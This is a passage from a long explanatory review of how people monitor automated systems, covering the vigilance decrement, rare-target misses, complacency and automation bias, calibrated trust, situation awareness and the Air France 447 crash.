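Both sides of that argument assumed that the observer was looking at the display and making a judgement each time, but people's attention also drifts. If the operator from the first row of the table keeps the same sensitivity and cutoff but pays no attention for a quarter of the time, and reports nothing during those lapses, the hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.0375. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.03 and a c of 0.76, as if the operator had become less sensitive and more cautious, though neither has happened.

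In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal, because two rates are not enough to distinguish these causes. A graph of "yes" answers against signal strength is an S-shaped curve. If observers become more cautious, the curve shifts sideways, because they need a stronger signal to say "yes". If they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people who are not attending miss an obvious signal as readily as a faint one. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last parts of a watch in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

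The loss of sensitivity has been the hardest of the three changes to replicate. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the same method to 553 people who had taken a different test. They found more caution and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's observers had to keep a standard in mind, and that their memory of it may have blurred while their eyesight did not get worse. This fits Parasuraman's result from four decades earlier. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, which used pairs of small marks at varying distances, also reports changes in caution, lapses and guessing without a change in sensitivity.

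Two recent experiments from the same laboratory in Santa Barbara gave different results on whether people lose sensitivity as they keep watching. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of pictures, most of them on screen for 0.8 seconds, and respond to the few that lasted 1.2 seconds. Observers lost sensitivity and became more cautious. In Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, the pictures lasted 1.64 or 2.04 seconds, and people had to answer "short" or "long" every time, so the researchers could tell a wrong answer from a missing one. People again became more cautious, but the small drop in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Missing answers became more common but did not account for this result.

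The better method in the later experiment may explain the different result. But the pictures also came about half as fast, and based on earlier work, a slower pace would be expected to protect sensitivity. Because the two experiments differed in both method and pace, comparing them cannot show which one mattered.

The evidence is very strong for growing caution and good for lapses. Sensitivity seems to fall in some tasks, mainly fast ones that rely on memory, though older studies probably overstated how often this happens. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley judge that caution accounts for most of the drop in raw detection rates.

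### Why it happens

The most popular explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the brain can restore it. People report high workload and stress during vigilance tasks, even though the tasks look restful. Fraulini and colleagues cite measurements in which blood flow to the brain rises at the start of a watch and then declines, and it declines more in tasks that require a remembered standard. Sensitivity losses follow the same pattern. But the measurements can't show whether the drop in blood flow causes the drop in attention or results from it, since a brain that is paying less attention may need less blood.

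Exhaustion also fits badly with some of Mackworth's own results. In one version of the clock test, he told people to expect a telephone message. After an hour, a caller urged them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. They had not rested, so they must still have had the ability to detect more signals before the call. Exhaustion does not explain why people grow cautious at slow, easy tasks, or why the performance of observers watching 36 sources stayed steady for hours.

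A rival view is that mental capacity stays the same, but people devote more of it to their own thoughts as the watch goes on. This could explain the lapses and the telephone call. It explains caution less well, because a wandering mind does not make people stricter about the events they do attend to. It may also be too human an explanation, since jumping spiders also decline at this kind of task and probably don't daydream. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which the spiders watched for targets over three periods of about four minutes. Their detection rate fell from 57% to 40%, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline.

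A third account holds that observers report fewer signals over time because they learn how rare the signals are. They start out expecting too many, often because signals were common in practice. In 1978 Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that people tended to report too many signals at first, then moved towards the true number. *Vigilance and Target Detection* supports this account with the finding that people who train with frequent signals later detect more than people who train with rare ones, even when both groups then face the same task.

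Learning explains the growth in caution better than the other two explanations do. But learning alone predicts that a break should make little difference, because observers would not forget how rare the signals were after half an hour of rest. Shalev notes that a half-hour break brought a full recovery in Mackworth's experiments. Learning also can't account for the sensitivity loss that Jane Mackworth and Taylor measured, since their observers already knew how the signals were distributed.

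Each account seems to be right about one part of the decline. Klein and Feltmate agree, and quote researchers who had reached this view by the 1970s. Some changes in performance over time may also partly offset others. Gyles and colleagues had 180 people play a cybersecurity officer who saw four new numbers every 1.5 seconds and had to judge whether they pointed to an attack. Over 12 minutes, their lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, but they also got better at estimating the average of the numbers, and the detection rate hardly changed. This is mildly encouraging for jobs that involve reading figures, though 12 minutes is short and attacks were common, at one trial in five.

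### The effect of rarity

Caution about rare events is not necessarily a failing. If an observer wants to be right as often as possible, and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of events that are signals and ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 2.5 and signals half the time, the best c is 0, and the observer catches 89% of them. If only one event in a hundred is a signal, the best c rises to 1.84. The observer then gives one false alarm in a thousand and catches just 28% of the signals. Nothing has happened to the observer's eyes or alertness. Most of the things that look like signals are not, and saying "no" is usually correct.

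A missed pump failure may be far worse than an unnecessary check. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c in the second case goes back to zero. But people seem to adjust to how often the signal comes, even when they know that a miss is serious.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later repeated the effect with simulated X-rays of luggage and traced it to a shift in criterion (people became less willing to report a target) rather than a loss of sensitivity. The effect differs from the vigilance decrement because it depends on how rare the targets are and can appear before people have been working for long.

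Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were positive, they missed 12%. That gap is larger than the entire two-hour decline on Mackworth's clock, though part of it may come from other differences between a test session and a working day, since people may try harder when they know someone is scoring them.

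### Does attention fade at work?

Evidence that people get worse over the course of a session is much weaker for real work. Robert Mackie (1987), in *Vigilance Research—Are We Ready for Countermeasures?*, doubted that the laboratory effect was well enough established in real operations to justify designing remedies for it. Volunteers in a typical experiment have had a few minutes of practice at a meaningless task and face no consequences if they fail, whereas a sonar operator has years of training and several tasks to do.

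The methods that make experiments easier to interpret can widen this gap. To measure sensitivity (d′) properly, researchers need false alarms, so they use faint signals or ask for an answer on every trial. In the 1970s, Jerison objected that a low number of false alarms was one of the defining features of watchkeeping, and that a task that forced people to make them might no longer be about sustained attention.

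Peter Hancock went further in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), calling the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical word for harm caused by the treatment itself. People can attend for hours to things they have chosen, such as a film or a card game. On his account, they fail when someone else makes them watch something with almost nothing of interest in it and doesn't let them look away. This would shift the blame from the watcher to whoever designed the job. But it is less reassuring about automation than it might seem, because many monitoring jobs impose these same conditions.

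The largest field test comes from breast screening in England, where two readers normally examine each woman's mammogram, working through the images in batches. If attention fades during a batch, both readers will perform worst on the same women, those at the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) therefore had the second reader go through the batch in reverse. Their trial, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, covered nearly 1.2 million women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

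*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 360 readers got faster and gave fewer false alarms over the course of a batch, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. This is an improvement, whereas the laboratory curves predict a decline. The batches were fairly short, with a median of 35 women, so the result doesn't rule out a decline over a long day.

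Airport baggage screeners did show a decline. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used four months of records from a system that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. When bags were coming through quickly, screeners caught fewer of the fake weapons in longer spells of work, and the drop appeared within the first ten minutes. They found no such drop at quieter times.

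One likely reason for the difference between the two jobs is pace. A radiologist can pause or spend longer on a difficult image, while passengers and their bags keep arriving whether the screener is ready or not. This fits the laboratory finding that fast events do the most harm, and Hancock's point about imposed tasks. The explanation is still a guess, because the jobs also differ in training, pay and what people look for.

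The signals in all of these studies were far more common than the faults a plant operator watches for. Signals made up a fifth of the events in the cybersecurity task and about one in a hundred on Mackworth's clock, and breast cancer turns up in roughly nine in every thousand women screened. A serious fault in a well-run reactor may occur once in several years. Nobody can run an experiment with an event that rare, because most volunteers would never see one. If people keep adjusting their criterion to what they have experienced, an operator who has watched ten thousand harmless fluctuations will need a great deal of evidence to believe that the next one is a real fault.

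## Why do people check less when a machine is usually right?

People whose only job is to watch become more reluctant to report a rare signal as time passes. Most people who supervise machines also have other work, and they can miss a failure because they look at the machine less. An operator at the chemical plant who has seen the temperature controller work perfectly for a year will probably spend much of the shift on paperwork and other equipment. Even an operator who isn't tired can miss a failure while working hard on these other tasks.

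In research on automation, complacency means checking a system less often than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. To show that someone is complacent, a researcher therefore has to know how often that person should have checked. Few early experiments worked this out, and much of the later debate is about whether they needed to.

### Reliable machines and busy people

The best-known experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on target with a joystick, kept fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and watched a set of engine gauges. An automatic system normally reset any gauge that went out of range, but sometimes it failed to, and the volunteer then had to notice the fault and correct it by hand.

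Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. For some volunteers the system always corrected 14 of them (87.5%), and for others always nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. On average, the system therefore missed about the same number of faults in the constant and variable groups. But volunteers caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, and only 33% when it stayed the same. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

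Parasuraman and colleagues then removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected failures very well, and the system's reliability made no difference. This is the main evidence that complacency is separate from the vigilance decrement. If watching the gauges had tired people, they should have done badly in this version too. More likely, people with three tasks had learned what to expect from the gauges and gave their attention to the other two tasks.

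*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* analyses a similar experiment that Bagheri and Jamieson later ran with 24 people and an eye tracker. When the system always corrected 87.5% of the faults, people detected fewer failures than any other group and also looked at the gauges less. People whose system always corrected 56.25% did not have the same trouble. This suggests that steady performance stops people checking only if the machine is also fairly good. The groups were small, so the comparison is rough.

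Even the better system in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes, which is far too often for a real autopilot. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman ran a more realistic test in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Many of the people doing all three tasks missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The extra late misses look like the vigilance decrement, so a busy operator probably suffers from both problems.

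### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of using other available evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. An error of commission happens when a person follows the machine's advice even though other evidence shows the advice is wrong.

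In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to events on its gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid did not flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

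The comparison with unaided students shows that the events were easy to spot and that having the aid made people worse at spotting them. The experiment deliberately included many aid failures, so this result does not mean the aid was harmful overall. An aid that fails once in ten thousand flights could cause the same kind of error and still prevent far more errors than it causes.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They shut down an engine after a warning message indicated a fire, even though the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

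A person who follows a machine's bad advice may never have looked at the other evidence, or may have looked and decided to believe the machine. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes experiments that could distinguish these cases. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, and a program diagnosed any fault. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly what each person had checked. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis.

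When the program eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the people who had opened them all accepted the wrong diagnosis. So people usually made the mistake because they hadn't checked, much as with the engine gauges.

In a new experiment, Manzey and colleagues found evidence of two other problems. Some people saw the contradictory readings and discounted them. Others opened the right readings but apparently did not take them in, like someone who looks at a watch and a moment later cannot say what time it is. Requiring people to open every reading would not help either group.

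Studies conflict on whether more automation makes this worse. Manzey and colleagues expected that it would, and gave 56 engineering students either no help or one of three versions of the program. The simplest version only diagnosed faults. Another also listed what to do, and the most advanced carried out the repair once the student approved. Automation bias appeared with all three versions and did not clearly increase from the simplest to the most advanced. But when Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested pilots with aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft, wrong information did more damage when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. Flying an iced-up aircraft and running a life-support system differ in too many ways to say why the results conflict.

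### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. On their account, people who have several things to do give less attention to whichever seems to need it least, which is likely to be a reliable machine. Because the machine is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and this makes the next check easier to skip.

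The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that this bias affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second person may therefore not solve the problem, since both people may rely on the same machine.

The conclusion about training is too strong if it means that training makes no difference. In the life-support studies, people who had seen the program fail during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Letting people see a machine fail seems to have some effect, whereas telling them it can fail seems to have little. But some people who had seen failures still followed the wrong diagnosis,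 so this training reduces unchecked acceptance without preventing it.

An attention-based account also helps explain the results for experts. Expertise helps people interpret a reading once they have looked at it, but it gives them no particular reason to look. Experts who have spent thousands of hours with a reliable machine have had more chances than novices to learn that looking is usually unnecessary.

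### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Checking too little is only one way to go wrong with automation. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted the ways people interact with machines into four patterns, and most later researchers have adopted their terms.

*Use*, the neutral term, means choosing to switch automation on or off. The plant's operator might leave the controller on during steady running and turn it off to start up the reactor. Trust, workload and risk all affect this choice and each other, and people differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley thought it hard to predict what any one person would do.

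*Misuse* is relying on automation too much, including through complacency and automation bias. An operator who goes all night without checking the controller's temperature reading against a separate thermometer may be misusing the controller. *Disuse* is relying on automation too little, as when operators ignore or switch off an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. Parasuraman and Riley blame many of these false alarms on designers, who often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

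*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for how this will affect the people who work with it, and the human job becomes whatever is left over. Bainbridge had made the same complaint in 1983. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse. If a manager installs a controller and gives its operator two more reactors to look after, the operator has to check each one less. An investigator who looked only at the operator's behaviour would call this misuse, though the manager's decision caused it.

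### Calibrated trust

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the right amount in terms of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust matters most when a machine is too complicated, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand completely. The operator can't work through the controller's program in the middle of the night, so he or she has to go by a general sense of how dependable it is.

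Trust is different from reliance, which means acting on what a machine does or advises without checking it. People may rely on a machine they have little trust in because they have no time to check it, or check one they do trust because the rules require it.

Lee and See argue that a person's trust should match the machine's reliability in different situations, not just its average reliability. Suppose the plant's controller fails on one ordinary night in a thousand, but on one start-up in twenty. An operator who trusts it equally in both situations might be about right on average, because start-ups are rare, but would trust it far too much during every start-up. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for how closely it follows a particular function of the machine or a change over time. An operator whose trust is specific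 will be more careful with the controller on the first night after a software update, and will keep trusting the pressure alarm when only the temperature alarm is faulty.

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, define calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. This standard is hard to meet because often nobody, including the manufacturer, knows those capabilities exactly. Kraus et al. also noted that there had been relatively little research on the psychological processes by which people come to trust a machine the right amount. Calibration is also difficult because people learn how reliable a machine is mainly by checking it. An operator who has stopped checking will not find out that the machine has got worse until it fails badly enough to be obvious.

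### When is a check worth making?

Someone whose trust in a machine matches its reliability still has to decide how often to check it. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that counting missed failures is not enough to show that people are complacent. A person can look at only one thing at a time, so even someone who divides attention as well as possible will miss some failures. People are complacent only if they check less often than the best rate, so researchers have to work out that rate first. Someone who checks more often is too sceptical and wastes time that other tasks need.

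The best rate of checking depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a program at a chemical plant writes the instructions for each batch, and a planner can check a set of instructions in 2 minutes. The check catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through loses 500 minutes of production. If p is the share of sets that contain an error, a check saves an average of p × 0.6 × 500 minutes, or 300p. This is more than the 2 minutes the check takes only if p is greater than 1 in 150.

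Suppose the program starts out making an error in one set of instructions in 50. A check takes 2 minutes and saves 6 on average, so the planner should check everything. An upgrade then cuts the error rate to one in 300. A check still takes 2 minutes but now saves only 1 on average, so the planner should stop checking. The company is still better off than before, because about three errors would get through in every thousand batches, compared with about eight when the planner checked all the old program's work. A researcher who measured only how often the planner checked, or what share of the errors the planner caught, would see a complete collapse in monitoring.

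The answer depends heavily on the other numbers, as the table shows. The check takes 2 minutes in every case.

| Situation | Cost of an error to the person deciding | Errors caught by a check | Checking pays if errors are more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 minutes | 60% | 1 in 150 |
| Checks are less effective | 500 minutes | 30% | 1 in 75 |
| Others bear nine-tenths of the loss | 50 minutes | 60% | 1 in 15 |
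| Error is a thousand times as costly | 500,000 minutes | 60% | 1 in 150,000 |

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. As a machine improves, people checking its work have fewer errors to find and may also miss a larger share of them. Both changes make each check less worthwhile.

The planner's decision can also be sensible for the planner and bad for everyone else. If other people, such as the plant's customers or neighbors, bear nine-tenths of the loss, a planner who considers only the remaining tenth will stop checking once errors are rarer than 1 in 15. For everyone together, checking is worthwhile until errors are rarer than 1 in 150. Between those two rates, other people lose more from skipped checks than the planner gains in saved time.

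Rare but very large losses cause a different problem. Suppose that, besides its ordinary errors, the upgraded program makes a dangerous error in one set of instructions in 20,000, and that this error wrecks a reactor and loses 100,000 minutes. If a check catches 60% of these errors too, it saves an average of 3 minutes on top of the 1 minute it saves on ordinary errors. A check then saves 4 minutes and takes 2, so the planner should go back to checking everything. But a planner who has handled 2,000 sets of instructions has about a 90% chance of never having seen a dangerous error. From experience alone, that planner would conclude that checks waste time. Each skipped check would seem to confirm this, and most planners would retire without learning they were wrong.

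Averages are also a poor guide when a loss is catastrophic. The calculation adds up minutes saved and lost over thousands of batches, but a company that goes bankrupt after an explosion can't make up the loss on later batches, and no number of saved minutes makes up for a death. In such cases it can be right to check even when checking takes more time on average than it saves.

This makes Moray and Inagaki's objection strong against experiments with low stakes. A volunteer who neglects the gauges in a simulator loses little, and may do better at the joystick task as a result. The objection is weaker against studies in which people accepted a wrong diagnosis that they could have caught with a few clicks, though even there, checking took time away from other tasks.

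Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing benchmark for the flight simulator. They measured how performance on each task depended on how often people looked at it, then calculated the best way to divide attention among the tasks. The best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, however reliable the automation was. People with the highly reliable system looked less often than this, which seems consistent with complacency. But their checking improved as the sessions went on, and by the eighth ten-minute block it was close to everyone else's. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this counts against complacency, because it should get worse the longer people work with a reliable machine.

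Their benchmark depends on how missed failures are counted. The model uses the *share* of failures a person misses, so missing both of the failures that a good system leaves in ten minutes is as bad as missing all seven that a poor system leaves. This is why the best rate of looking came out almost the same for both systems. If each missed failure counted the same, as in the planner's calculation, people with the better system would have less reason to look at the gauges, and some of their apparent neglect would be sensible. The simulator's instructions described the three tasks as equally important, but this does not settle which way of counting is right.

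### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could show them to be false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

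The first charge applies when an investigator blames complacency for a crew's failure to notice that the autopilot has switched off, but the only evidence of complacency is that failure. The explanation then just redescribes the event. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

The criticism that "complacency" is only a label is fair for many accident reports, but less so for the best experiments. The claim that busy people shift their attention away from reliable machines is testable, because the effect should disappear when people have nothing else to do, as it did in 1993. Parts of the claim can also be measured, such as how often people look at a gauge or open a reading. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated network that reproduces the basic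 effect, the influence of changing reliability, and what happens when the machine hands control back to the person from time to time. This does not prove that people's minds work the same way, but it offers a possible explanation of complacency rather than just a name for it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to Dekker and Hollnagel, and to a related paper by Dekker and David Woods, by defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physical signs and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, a pilot who has lost track of the situation may still land safely because nothing goes wrong. The three researchers also rejected the charge that such concepts could not be proved false. Their reply is persuasive about these three concepts,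 which many experiments support. But they did not set out to defend complacency, the example Dekker and Hollnagel had chosen.

In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend their earlier criticism to the whole field. They object to the common assumption that people are components of a work system, which they trace to eighteenth-century comparisons between humans and machines. In their view, asking why the human component failed to check is the wrong question because it already makes that assumption.

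The word "complacency" also has the practical drawback of sounding like an accusation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." It also describes a British case that didn't involve automation, in which a team of railway workers walking along the track near Doncaster in May 2015 narrowly escaped being hit by a train. The team agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked the same way earlier that day with trains running, and nothing had happened. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch identified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents it examined from 2005 onwards, but such a common factor gives little idea of what to change in any one case.

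Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose proposal Aerossurance discusses, would ask whether people had underestimated the risk or had understood and accepted it. The same question is useful for automation. An operator who believes the controller never fails needs to see its failure record, while one who knows the record but has time to check only one of three reactors needs less work or more help.

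## What happens when the monitor has to take over?

Noticing that a machine has failed is only the first step in taking over from it. Suppose the temperature controller at the chemical plant switches itself off at three in the morning. The operator has to notice, understand what state the reactor is in, decide what to do, and turn the valve by hand. The reactor keeps warming up, so time lost at one step leaves less for the others. When a car's automatic steering switches off, the driver goes through the same four steps in a few seconds.

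People can look at all the information they need and still miss a mistake. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a diagnostic program gave a wrong diagnosis after about two hours of correct ones. Of the 14 students who worked without the program, 13 identified that fault correctly. Of the 42 who had it, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. Students who caught it had slowed down and spent longer on each reading, while the others kept to their usual pace.

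### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Mica Endsley, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, treats these as three levels, and someone can have the first without the other two. At the first level, an operator knows that the reactor is at 190 degrees. At the second, the operator also realises that this is ten degrees too hot with the cooling valve fully open, so the cooling must be faulty. At the third, the operator can tell that the pressure will reach its limit in about six minutes.

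Endsley usually measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking people what was going on. This method measures awareness separately from performance, but researchers disagree about which questions matter.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on losing track of the situation. Endsley and Kiris gave students a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. They compared five levels of control, from students making every decision themselves to the program making and carrying out every one. Then the program failed, and the students had to decide alone.

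Students who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide after the failure than students who had worked by hand throughout. They also had lower situation awareness, though the loss was smaller with intermediate levels of control. Most of the loss was at the second level of awareness. Students could still report the basic facts but understood less of what they meant for the task.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. People who choose a route themselves have to compare it with the alternatives, and they remember some of the reasons afterwards. They can skip this comparison when they watch a program choose. Memory researchers have similarly found that people remember words they came up with themselves better than words they only read.

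Competing tasks can't explain this result, because the students only had to navigate. In the engine-gauge experiments, by contrast, people neglected a reliable machine mainly when they had other things to do. If Endsley and Kiris are right, a plant operator would be slow to take over even with no paperwork to do. Their evidence is indirect, though. Low awareness and slow decisions occurred together, but one may not have caused the other. The students' routes also didn't affect anyone's safety.

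### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what happened from flight recorders that search teams raised from the Atlantic 23 months later.

At about two in the morning, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet. Then ice crystals most likely blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic throttle.

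The computers also changed how the controls worked. An A330 normally prevents its pilots from stalling it, but the aircraft lost this protection when its airspeed readings became unreliable. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Seconds after the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The less experienced co-pilot takes the controls, fights a roll to the right and pulls the nose up |
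| 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying applies full power and pulls the nose up |
| 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The recording ends |

The crew were still paying attention after hours of watching. They noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, because it sounds an alarm and shows a light when it does. But the disconnection was a consequence of the problem, and no message gave the cause. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, yet the screen listed only the effects. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could have made a crew fear flying too fast and raise the nose.

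Even so, the co-pilot who was not flying came close to the right diagnosis within 11 seconds. Neither pilot called for Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both had practised the failure in a simulator some months earlier, but without the stream of messages they now faced, and they did not connect the two situations.

They also never mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA offered several possible reasons. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Two brief stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, had disappeared and come back, and was now indicating that the nose should go up. The pilot may also have believed that this aircraft could not stall.

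When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle, and the stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he needed to, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it. The BEA doubted that, by this point, even a crew who understood the situation could have recovered.

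When deciding what to do, neither co-pilot said what he was trying to achieve. The one who was not flying asked several times for a descent but did not name an altitude or a nose angle. The other agreed and lowered the nose, though not enough to stop the climb. They settled into separate tasks, one struggling with the controls and the other reading messages and calling the captain.

An airliner at 35,000 feet has little margin between its normal angle to the air and the angle at which it stalls, so it needs small control movements. Within the first few seconds, the pilot made large ones, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. In less than a minute it had left the range of conditions in which it could fly. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and they had met stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew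 a stall was coming.

The failures were in monitoring, design and training. The co-pilot who was not flying should have been watching the flight path, but he was looking at the messages as the climb began. Both pilots' silence about the stall warning was also partly a monitoring failure. The design failures were the missing airspeed message, the flight director's return and the warning that stopped during a stall. The pilots also lacked practice at high altitude, though the BEA noted that their training had met the regulations.

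The BEA studied earlier incidents in which crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise, as on Flight 447. None of those crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Their aircraft still stayed close to their flight paths and landed safely. Poor understanding was therefore common and usually survivable, and the long climb seems to have made it fatal on Flight 447.

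The BEA also criticised the assumption behind the safety rules that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. Designers had treated these steps as two lines of defence, but both depended on the same two startled pilots. Once the pilots had lost control of the flight path, they couldn't diagnose the fault, and without a diagnosis they couldn't regain control.

French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding errors but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court pointed to known icing of the speed tubes and inadequate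 pilot training. The icing was certainly known before the crash, and Air France had fitted the first aircraft in its fleet with new tubes on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. Airbus said it would appeal, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to find out whether people generally take over less well from more automated machines. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They expected more automation to improve performance while the machine worked and make it worse after the machine broke down. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

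They first ranked the versions of the machine within each experiment, with working by hand lowest. One version ranked above another if it covered a later stage of the task, had more authority at the same stage, or both. At the plant, a program that diagnoses overheating would rank below one that also recommends cutting the feed, which would rank below one that cuts the feed itself. This method could not rank a program with a lot of authority over diagnosis against one with a little authority over action, but none of the experiments included such a pair.

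They then ranked how well people did with each version, and gave two versions different ranks only when the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

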